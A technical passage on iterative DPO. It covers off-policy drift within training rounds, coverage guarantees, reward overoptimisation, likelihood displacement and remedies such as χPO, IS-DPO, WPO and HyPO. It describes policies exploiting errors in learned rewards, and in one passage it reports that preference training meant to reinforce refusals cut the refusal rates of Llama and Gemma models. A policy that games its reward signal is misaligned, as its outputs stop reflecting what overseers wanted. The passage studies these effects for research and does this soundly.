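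In recipes that continue from the latest model, the loss is at first averaged over the kind of responses the model writes, but the data is off-policy after the first update. Suppose the model starts ending its answers with an irrelevant joke halfway through a round. If no response in the batch ends that way, no term of the loss includes such a joke, and the loss can keep falling while the jokes become more common.

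The frozen average would do no harm if one policy in the model's range fit the labeller's preferences on every possible pair and the data covered every response that matters. Such a policy minimises the expected loss on each pair separately, so it makes no difference how often each pair occurs. Agarwal and colleagues call the first condition realisability and point out that it makes the optimal policy independent of the data distribution. For the same reason, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* lists as an advantage of DPO that its loss does not rely on how the samples were generated. But a real round does not meet the second condition, because it has only a handful of pairs per prompt, out of too many possible responses to list, and the loss does not directly constrain the rest.

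### Three responses and one comparison

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The same model is the sampling policy. It writes A and B, and the labeller prefers A. Two samples miss C 81% of the time. The table compares two policies that training on this single pair could produce.

| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
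|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Probability of B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Ratio of A to B | 1.25 | 4 | 4 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.12 | 2.0 |

Both policies make A four times as likely as B. The implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times \log(4/1.25) \approx 0.116$ for both, so the loss is the same. Policy 1 has moved probability from the rejected response, B, to the preferred one, A. Policy 2 rarely produces A or B and almost always produces C, which nobody has judged.

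Whether that is harmful depends on C's true reward, which is missing from the data. Suppose A has a true reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If C has a reward of −1, Policy 1 scores about 0.61 on the RLHF objective and Policy 2 about −1.11. If C has a reward of 2, Policy 1 scores 0.91 and Policy 2 scores 1.74. The recorded comparison fits both cases equally well.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme version of this example. The reference model never generates the third response, and the data again contains a single comparison between the other two. A policy that generates the preferred response 10% of the time and the unseen one 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss, because it never generates the rejected one. PPO cannot reach this policy, because its optimum multiplies the reference probabilities, so a response with zero probability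 under the reference model keeps zero probability. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss.

Although the loss permits Policy 2, training may not reach it. If the model stored a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, gradient descent on this pair would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was four times as likely as B, the probabilities would be about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, which is close to Policy 1. But a neural network shares its weights among all responses, so an update that changes the scores of A and B also changes C's. Xu and colleagues observed this effect in small neural networks with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO in one case raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. How far a large model drifts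 during a round therefore has to be measured, because the loss alone doesn't determine it.

In the next round, Policy 2 becomes the sampling policy, C makes up 95% of its samples, and the labeller sees C for the first time. Correcting the policy still requires another answer to compare with C, but four samples from Policy 2 are all C about 81% of the time, and sixteen are all C about 44% of the time. (In a real model, C would be a type of answer with many wordings, so the labeller could at least rank the variants.) Once a pair of A and C is sampled, its label will push C down if C is bad and support it if C is good. No such label can arrive during the round that produced Policy 2, however long that round lasts.

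### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues formalized the argument. They evaluate a policy by $J(\pi)$, the usual RLHF objective with the true reward, and call its KL term the reverse KL. In their setting, the reference model also generated the data, as it does in any round that uses the latest model as the reference.

They then make a generous assumption about DPO. Over responses from the reference model, the implicit reward (with the usual constant for each prompt added) has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. DPO has learned its data well, in other words. Under global coverage with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, this is enough:

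$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

Without global coverage the guarantee disappears completely. Some policy then meets the same accuracy assumption and has $J = -\infty$.

The proof uses three responses again, but now the reference model assigns C zero probability. The optimal policy divides all its probability between A and B. The assumption just allows a policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Because the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, this error multiplies the optimal probabilities of A and B by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$. They then add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to C. Since the reference probability of C is zero, the log ratio for C is infinite, and so is the reverse KL.

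Small errors can move a lot of probability this way. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 in each implicit reward moves 9.5% of the probability to C, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. Song and colleagues designed the proof to improve on the example by Xu and colleagues, which assumes that the labeller always prefers the same response. That would require an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model.

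No language model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite divergence is a limiting case, but the divergence can still be large without changing the DPO loss. If the reference probability of C in the table were one in a million, with A and B in the same proportion as before, Policy 2 would have a KL divergence of about 13, and its DPO loss would still be 0.637. Global coverage also technically holds for any real model, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least one divided by the probability of the rarest response. If that response has a log probability of −40, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $2 \times 10^{17}$, and a bound with such a large factor is too loose to be useful.

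Online RLHF in two stages, with a reward model fitted to the same pairs, fares better. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The best policy for those scores is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z$, where the exponential is at most $e^{R'/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least $e^{-R'/\beta}$. No response can become more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as before, which gives

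$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The policy is certain to stay within this distance of the reference model, so local coverage is enough. The performance gap is then at most of order $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the largest probability ratio among policies within that distance and $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's error.

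RLHF and DPO learn from the same labels, so new labels cannot explain the difference between them. Song and colleagues attribute it to RLHF's bounded scores and to its KL penalty, which RLHF computes on samples from the current policy. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound, and DPO controls divergence only at the recorded responses. Fresh samples would therefore be useful within a round even without labels, and Song and colleagues based a hybrid remedy on this idea.

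The result also explains why DPO and RLHF can be equivalent in the derivation but differ in practice. The equivalence requires the implicit reward to be correct for every response, but training on a sample can at best make it correct on average over the distribution the sample came from.

It is less certain how much the separation matters for real models. The negative half shows that a bad policy exists among those that fit the data, but not that training will find it. The positive half can also be weak. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL bound is 20, and some responses may still become almost 500 million times as likely. Song and colleagues concede that the local constant can be exponentially large, and they do not know whether online RLHF needs local coverage.

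Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) go further in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treating the two methods as sharing one weakness. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in rewards learned offline, whether those rewards are explicit or implicit. On this view, fresh samples limit an otherwise unlimited risk, but the remaining risk may still be large.

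Agarwal and colleagues proved a more favourable result for DPO that requires coverage only of the best policy's responses. But they assume that every log probability lies within $R/4$ of zero, and their bound contains a factor of $e^{R}$. A response with a log probability of −40 requires $R$ to be at least 160, which makes that factor at least $e^{160}$. For whole responses from a language model, this theorem is therefore no more reassuring than the one that requires global coverage.

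### What carries over from offline reinforcement learning

The strongest link to offline reinforcement learning is extrapolation. When a round of DPO changes the probability of a response that no pair contains, it involves what Levine and colleagues call a counterfactual, or "what if", question. Huang and colleagues use this to distinguish overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns noise in the examples it saw. An overoptimised policy has moved to responses whose quality cannot be determined from the data.

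The mathematical tools carry over too. A standard measure from offline reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues adopt, is the coverage coefficient

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two policies agree. In the three-response example, it is about 1.2 for Policy 1 and 9.0 for Policy 2, and its maximum is 10, for a policy that always writes C. The amount of data an ordinary learner needs grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies it might choose, which is 10 here. A pessimistic learner marks down any response it has little evidence about, so the amount it needs grows only with the coefficient of the policy it is meant to match, which is about 1.2 if that policy is Policy 1.

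Overoptimisation within a round could come from too little information in the data, in which case only new samples would help. Huang and colleagues argue that existing methods also make poor use of the information they have, and they propose a pessimistic variant of DPO. But if C is in fact the best response, a pessimistic learner will avoid it until a later round happens to sample it.

Extrapolation can also succeed. In an example from Song and colleagues, the reward depends linearly on a few features of each response. Suppose three responses lie along a line of increasing quality, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and the data compares only the two worse ones. A learner that has picked up the trend will correctly raise the probability of the unseen third response and lower the other two. (The printed proof gives the two reward weights in the reverse order, which would make the unseen response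 the worst, but the argument works once they are swapped.) In a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and preferences among only 50 responses, both DPO and online RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data.

When the probability of the preferred responses falls, the model may have shifted probability to better responses or to worse ones. The pairs in the batch don't show which, so the fall is not a sure sign of failure.

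### Where the analogy stops

Offline reinforcement learning has a further difficulty that a round of DPO mostly avoids. Many of its algorithms learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They train it on its own predictions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. If the dataset hardly covers $a'$, its value is a guess. Suppose the guess is 10 points too high. The update passes nearly all of that error back to the situation before, and the next update passes it back again. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) names this spread of extrapolated values as a basic hazard of the field.

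*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) separates the hazard of offline RL into two parts. The first is distribution shift, which makes it hard to evaluate any policy that differs much from the one that collected the data. The second, iterative error exploitation, adds to this when an algorithm repeatedly improves its policy against estimates from the same data. Each improvement favours actions whose value is overestimated, and the overestimates carry over into the next set of estimates.

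A one-step method avoids repeated evaluation and improvement by estimating the value function of the data-collecting policy once and improving on that policy once. On a benchmark of simulated robots, this usually beat more elaborate methods. For a one-legged hopping robot with data from a moderately good policy, a single step scored 83.3, while an iterative version of the same algorithm scored 54.2. Iteration was better when a random policy had collected the data, scoring 16.3 for a simulated running robot compared with 6.9 for a single step.

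A round of DPO is closer to the single-step case. It trains on the labeller's judgements of recorded responses, and the target includes none of the model's own estimates. The whole response counts as one action, so no error can propagate back from a later state. The imitation-learning bounds of $H^2\varepsilon$ and $H\varepsilon$ differ by a factor of 100 over 100 steps but are identical when $H = 1$. The severe failures of value-based offline learning are therefore not good evidence of how iterative DPO will perform.

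Even if we treat a response as a single action, its length still affects the coverage constant. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a policy that makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely makes the whole response about 17,000 times more likely. Treating the response as a single action fails when a model talks with a user over several turns or calls outside tools, because the text then depends on more than the model's own choices.

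Policies can also exploit errors across rounds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that this iterative error exploitation requires only that the errors stay much the same from one policy to the next. Collecting fresh responses in every round usually changes the errors. But if one frozen reward model labels the responses in every round, its mistakes persist, and each new policy can exploit them a little further.

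### PPO and GRPO also reuse their batches

This description arguably fits the online methods too. PPO normally performs several updates on each batch of responses, and GRPO often does the same. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes its training cycle in terms that would also fit iterative DPO: a frozen copy of the current policy generates a fixed batch, and the copy stays unchanged while several updates use that batch.

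The objection is correct about the structure, but the methods differ partly in how many updates they make before refreshing the samples. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* gives four updates per batch as typical and calls the method "near on-policy" for that reason. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that most open-source versions of GRPO refresh the samples after every update. *AIPO* (2024), a paper on the training objective in iterative preference optimisation, uses 20,000 pairs per round in batches of 256, or about 78 updates on data from one frozen model.

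Rounds can be much larger. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) used about 160,000 mathematics prompts in each round. It split a larger collection into rounds because a single huge round would make it harder to keep the policy from shifting.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* places all these methods on one scale, the number of weight updates, $s$, between refreshes of the sampling model. Fully online training has $s = 1$, and training on a fixed dataset has $s = \infty$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that iterative DPO becomes online DPO when each round shrinks to a single example. With larger rounds, the survey classes iterative DPO as a hybrid that samples online but optimises the loss offline.

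The remaining difference is one of kind, and it lies in how PPO and GRPO treat old samples. Both use importance ratios, which compare a response's probability under the trained policy $\pi$ with its probability under the sampling policy $\mu$. Reweighting by this ratio turns an average over old samples into an average over new ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right].$$

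In the three-response example, Policy 2 writes C 9.5 times as often as the sampling policy did, so reweighting would count each recorded C 9.5 times. But reweighting can't account for responses missing from the batch. About 19% of 16-sample batches contain no C, and the reweighted average then omits the response that Policy 2 writes 95% of the time.

Large ratios also make the estimate erratic, so PPO clips them. In the form given by *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), each token contributes

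$$\min\big(r_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the token's importance ratio, and the advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the policy update once it has become 20% more likely than when the model generated it, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less likely.

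For the pair in the example, this objective gives different values to the two policies that DPO scores equally. If each response is one token and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, GRPO subtracts the group average to get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The clipped objective, averaged over the two responses, is 0 at the start of training. It rises to 0.1 for Policy 1 and falls to −0.18 for Policy 2. Nobody has labelled C here either. Policy 2 scores badly because A, which got the higher reward, has dropped to 8% of its former probability.

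DPO with a moving reference computes the same ratios, because its reference model is the sampling policy. The ratios are 1.44 for A and 0.45 for B under Policy 1, and 0.08 and 0.025 under Policy 2. But the DPO loss depends only on A's ratio divided by B's, which is 3.2 in each case, so the loss is the same for the two policies even though A and B have both nearly vanished under Policy 2.

A small experiment suggests that how training corrects for the age of the data can matter more than the age itself. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about one billion parameters with GRPO on school mathematics problems, using each batch of 256 responses for 32 consecutive updates. Two versions with clipped ratios solved between 52.1% and 53.8% of the problems, compared with 52.6% for training on fresh samples. Ignoring the age of the data, or using the ratios without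 clipping, lowered accuracy by between 3.5 and 6.3 percentage points. The evidence is thin because the experiment used one small model and two runs per setting, and none of the versions used the DPO loss. Still, 32 updates per batch is much closer to a short round of iterative DPO than to GRPO's usual four.

However, clipping is a rough safeguard. PPO's original justification relies on a separate advantage for each token, but GRPO gives every token the advantage of the whole response. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that the proof therefore does not apply to GRPO, so its experiments ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

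*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the ratio of a single token is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. A token that goes from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 and triggers the clip, although less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 stays just inside the limit, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that PPO limits a noisy, single-sample estimate of the quantity that matters, which is an average over all possible tokens. Changes within the limit also multiply over a response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 20% more likely, no token has exceeded its limit, but the response becomes about $7 \times 10^{15}$ times as likely.

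## What goes wrong within a round, and the remedies

The DPO loss has no clip, so a pair can keep changing the policy no matter how far the policy has moved since sampling. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a fixed preference dataset, three losses including DPO, and seven values of $\beta$. At several points during one pass over the data, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

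Most of the 6.9B runs with a weak KL penalty reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data. The win rate then fell while the KL divergence from the reference model kept growing. Training used each pair only once, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

This is overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured in RLHF with a separate reward model. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues trained a second reward model on its verdicts and tracked the gold score while they optimised against the second model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

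$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Rafailov and colleagues found that it also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more than it supports this particular formula.

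The 1B model began to overoptimise almost immediately, and the larger models did so later. IPO was the loss least prone to overoptimisation. It aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so developers have to sample from the policy to notice the decline.

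Responses also tend to get longer. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found that DPO-trained models keep giving longer answers after quality stops improving. Length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and under a tight KL penalty, which suggests that a model with little capacity or freedom relies on simple features of the data. Adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

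### Both responses become less likely

During DPO training, the preferred responses often lose probability along with the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses.

Some decline is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so these resemble samples from the reference model. The average log ratio over such samples is

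$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

which starts at zero and can only be negative once the models differ. In the summarisation experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, then declined.

When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer, the harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues studied a very simple case, training on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase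 "yes".

A model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a vector it computes for the context and a stored vector for that token. Training on a preference moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In this invented two-dimensional example, the preferred token's vector is (−1, 0) and the rejected token's is (−1.5, 1), so the direction is (0.5, −1).

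| Token | Stored vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | (1, 0) | +0.5 |

The loss falls because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never". But both words are negative, and subtracting "Never", the stronger negative, from "No" leaves a direction that favours "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's context vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, the score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Pairs with higher scores reduced the preferred responses' probability more, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted the size of the reduction.

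Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each from the model itself, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%.

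These pairs were on-policy when training began, as in a round of iterative DPO, so fresh data does not prevent the problem. Training on human-labeled responses from a range of other models did not cause it. The similarity of the two responses seems to matter more here than which model produced them. This is a concern for later rounds, when a model's answers to a prompt may all be similar.

### The 3D-properties

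Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe a sequence of three effects. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. Their argument starts from the fact that, with the reference model fixed, the DPO loss on a pair depends only on $\pi^-/\pi^+$, the rejected response's probability divided by the preferred one's. It follows that

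$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

The loss has equal and opposite gradients with respect to the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Once the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability, but this ratio overstates the imbalance because training changes the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. The more convincing part of the explanation is that the two responses often share wording, so pushing down the rejected one also pushes down the preferred one. If their combined probability falls, other responses must gain, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports such a shift towards responses outside the data.

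Yan and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in the data. The effect was mildest when both responses in each pair were likely under the starting policy, because the rejected response's probability then took longer to approach zero.

They found a similar pattern when they trained Baichuan2-13B on mathematics problems. GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the original model's solutions. Training on pairs of the model's own solutions raised this to 37.1%, and the rejected solutions lost probability more slowly than in the other versions. Training on the dataset's solutions paired with rejected ones from a different model lowered it to 26.8%. The two kinds of pair also differed in quality, so the result does not isolate the effect of distribution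 shift. The 33B model started at 44.5% and rose to 47.5% with the first kind of pair and 46.6% with the second.

### Ranking unfamiliar responses

When probability moves to unlabelled responses, DPO's implicit reward determines which of them become more likely. Lin and colleagues found that this reward was on average 3 percentage points less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data.

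The separate model was more accurate than the implicit reward in over 90% of comparisons on unfamiliar data, against 52% on familiar data. In the worst case, the implicit reward was 7 points less accurate.

Iterative DPO itself causes one kind of shift, because the responses can change while the prompts stay the same. Lin and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rank responses from Llama 3 8B before and after iterative DPO. The implicit reward was again less accurate than the separate reward model. Even a deficit of 3 points matters, because in DPO the implicit reward is also the policy, so an error in ranking is also an error in how often the model writes each response.

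### Supporting the preferred response

The most direct remedy for likelihood displacement is the term Pang and colleagues added to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the preferred response likely. In the refusal experiment, a term of this kind stopped the refusal rate from falling. Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores and training on them with the ordinary DPO loss. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

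Filtering suits iterative DPO because the model can generate more pairs to replace the discarded ones. It also favours pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which are the most informative for this task. But a filter that removes similar pairs will also remove many that capture fine distinctions between good answers.

Yan and colleagues gave the preferred and rejected responses separate $\beta$ coefficients to reduce the rejected response's influence. In a poetry task, they kept the preferred response's coefficient at 0.1, and lowering the rejected response's coefficient to about 0.08 improved performance. Lowering it further did not consistently improve performance, and they warn that it makes training more like imitation of the preferred responses.

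The likelihood term does not solve overoptimisation in general. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B Llama model on summarisation with a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). The performance of DPO with this term still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, as did that of DPO with a length penalty.

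### Pessimism

Another approach is to lower the score of any response about which the data says little. Xiong and colleagues proved an offline guarantee of this kind for rewards that depend linearly on a response's features. Suppose an estimated reward $\hat r$ is always within $\Gamma(x,y)$ of the true reward, where $\Gamma$ is larger for responses with poorly represented features. The learner optimises $\hat r - \Gamma$, which never exceeds the true reward and never falls more than $2\Gamma$ below it. The resulting policy $\hat\pi$ therefore satisfies

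$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\Gamma(x,y)\big].$$

The bound includes uncertainty only about the best policy's responses. An unlabelled bad response does no harm, because its penalty keeps its reward from being overestimated.

A large language model has no obvious formula for $\Gamma$. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for one by treating the increase in a response's probability as a sign of uncertainty. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes the implicit reward to

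$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term, which is new, makes little difference when the ratio is small but dominates when it is large. At $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward of 1 requires a response to be about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model with DPO, but only about 8 times as likely with χPO. χPO also distinguishes between the two policies that DPO scored equally in the three-response example, with a loss of 0.59 for Policy 1 and 0.63 for Policy 2.

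One of Huang and colleagues' bounds shows the cost of too much or too little caution. Its main terms are

$$2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + 2\beta C + \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data covers the best policy and $\varepsilon^2$ is the statistical error. A large $\beta$ increases the second term and a small $\beta$ the third. Setting $\beta = 2\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes the total $8\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, but developers do not know $C$ in practice.

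In the summarisation experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimisation at $\beta = 0.01$. It beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 6.9% to 5.8%, but did worse on a dialogue dataset, where it won 67.2% of comparisons with the preferred responses, against 71.1% for DPO.

### Reweighting old pairs

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty that DPO is meant to include. Let $\rho$ be the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Near the start of training, when $\rho$ is close to zero, the loss on a pair is approximately

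$$0.693 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The second term widens the gap and the third limits it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the third term's gradient would be proportional to that of the true KL penalty. With frozen pairs, this proportionality fails as the policy moves away from the one that generated them. For example, if both responses lose probability at the same rate, $\rho$ does not change and the third term does not counteract the drop.

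They checked this in a problem with four possible responses. When $\beta$ was large, the restraining term pointed in nearly the same direction as the true KL gradient. When $\beta$ was small and the policy moved further, the agreement quickly weakened, and the two could point in opposite directions.

Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's contribution by an importance weight,

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

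on the assumption that the reference model wrote the responses. As with PPO's ratios, the old pairs then stand in for new ones, provided that the two models can write the same responses.

In the earlier example, the preferred response rose from a log probability of −40 to −38 while the rejected one fell from −38 to −43, so the pair's weight is $e^{2-5} \approx 0.05$. If both log probabilities instead fall, to −43 and −48, the gap and the DPO loss are the same, but the weight is $e^{-13}$, or about two millionths, and the pair has almost no further influence. This works like automatic early stopping, and at $\beta = 0.01$ training effectively halted at a KL divergence of about 30. But it does not bring back a policy that has already moved to bad responses, because the batch contains no labels for them.

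The weights are products over every token of two responses, so a few pairs can receive very large weights and dominate an update. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but the text describes a cap.) Lowering the cap makes the estimate less erratic but also less faithful to the current policy. A cap of about 2.7 worked best. With this method, the model won 74.0% of comparisons in the dialogue test, 3 points more than with DPO.

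Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, take a rougher approach that controls the variance better. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Each response's weight is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so long responses do not automatically get tiny weights. The method then adjusts each token's probability for how confident the model is at that point:

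$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. Without it, a typical response to an open-ended prompt would get a low weight because many continuations are plausible.

When trained on a dataset written by other models, Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO, averaged over five runs. WPO without its adjustment for confidence reached 22.0%. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. Most of the benefit came from weighting the rejected responses, which makes sense because there is little point in teaching a model to avoid answers it would never give.

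WPO does not divide by the probability under the model that generated the data, so it is not a true importance correction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO's weights are correct only if that model gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does. The same paper still found that WPO consistently improved on DPO. Its success may therefore come more from concentrating on relevant pairs than from simulating new data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO still falls short of training on fresh responses.

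### Fresh samples without new labels

Reweighting cannot reveal a response that is missing from the batch, but sampling from the current policy can. Song and colleagues use this in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from new, unlabelled responses. The gradient of that penalty is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

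If the policy starts generating a response much more often than the reference model does, the response will soon turn up in the samples, and the penalty will lower its probability. This works even if no labelled pair contains anything like it. On summarisation, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO, and it also outperformed DPO on general chat benchmarks.

The method is less convenient than DPO because the model has to generate text during training. It still needs no labeller or reward model during training, so it suits cases where human judgments are the main expense. Without either, however, it can't distinguish harmful new responses from good ones, so it discourages both. Even with a limit on the KL divergence, uncommon responses can become far more likely.

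### Stopping earlier and sampling again

Early stopping requires no change to the loss. Developers save the model at intervals, sample responses from each saved version and keep the version with the best responses. The peaks at 25% and 30–40% of the data suggest checking well before the first pass ends, at least when the KL penalty is weak. The judge of these responses must be better than the training signal, or it may select the version that exploits that signal most.

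Stopping early wastes data, however. If a round has 20,000 pairs and quality peaks after 5,000, the other 15,000 are generated and labelled but never used. An alternative is to divide the prompts into four rounds of 5,000 and sample each batch from the latest model. The total number of responses and labels stays the same, but the policy has less time to move away from each batch. Switching between generation and training adds delay, though, and each round has a smaller variety of prompts.

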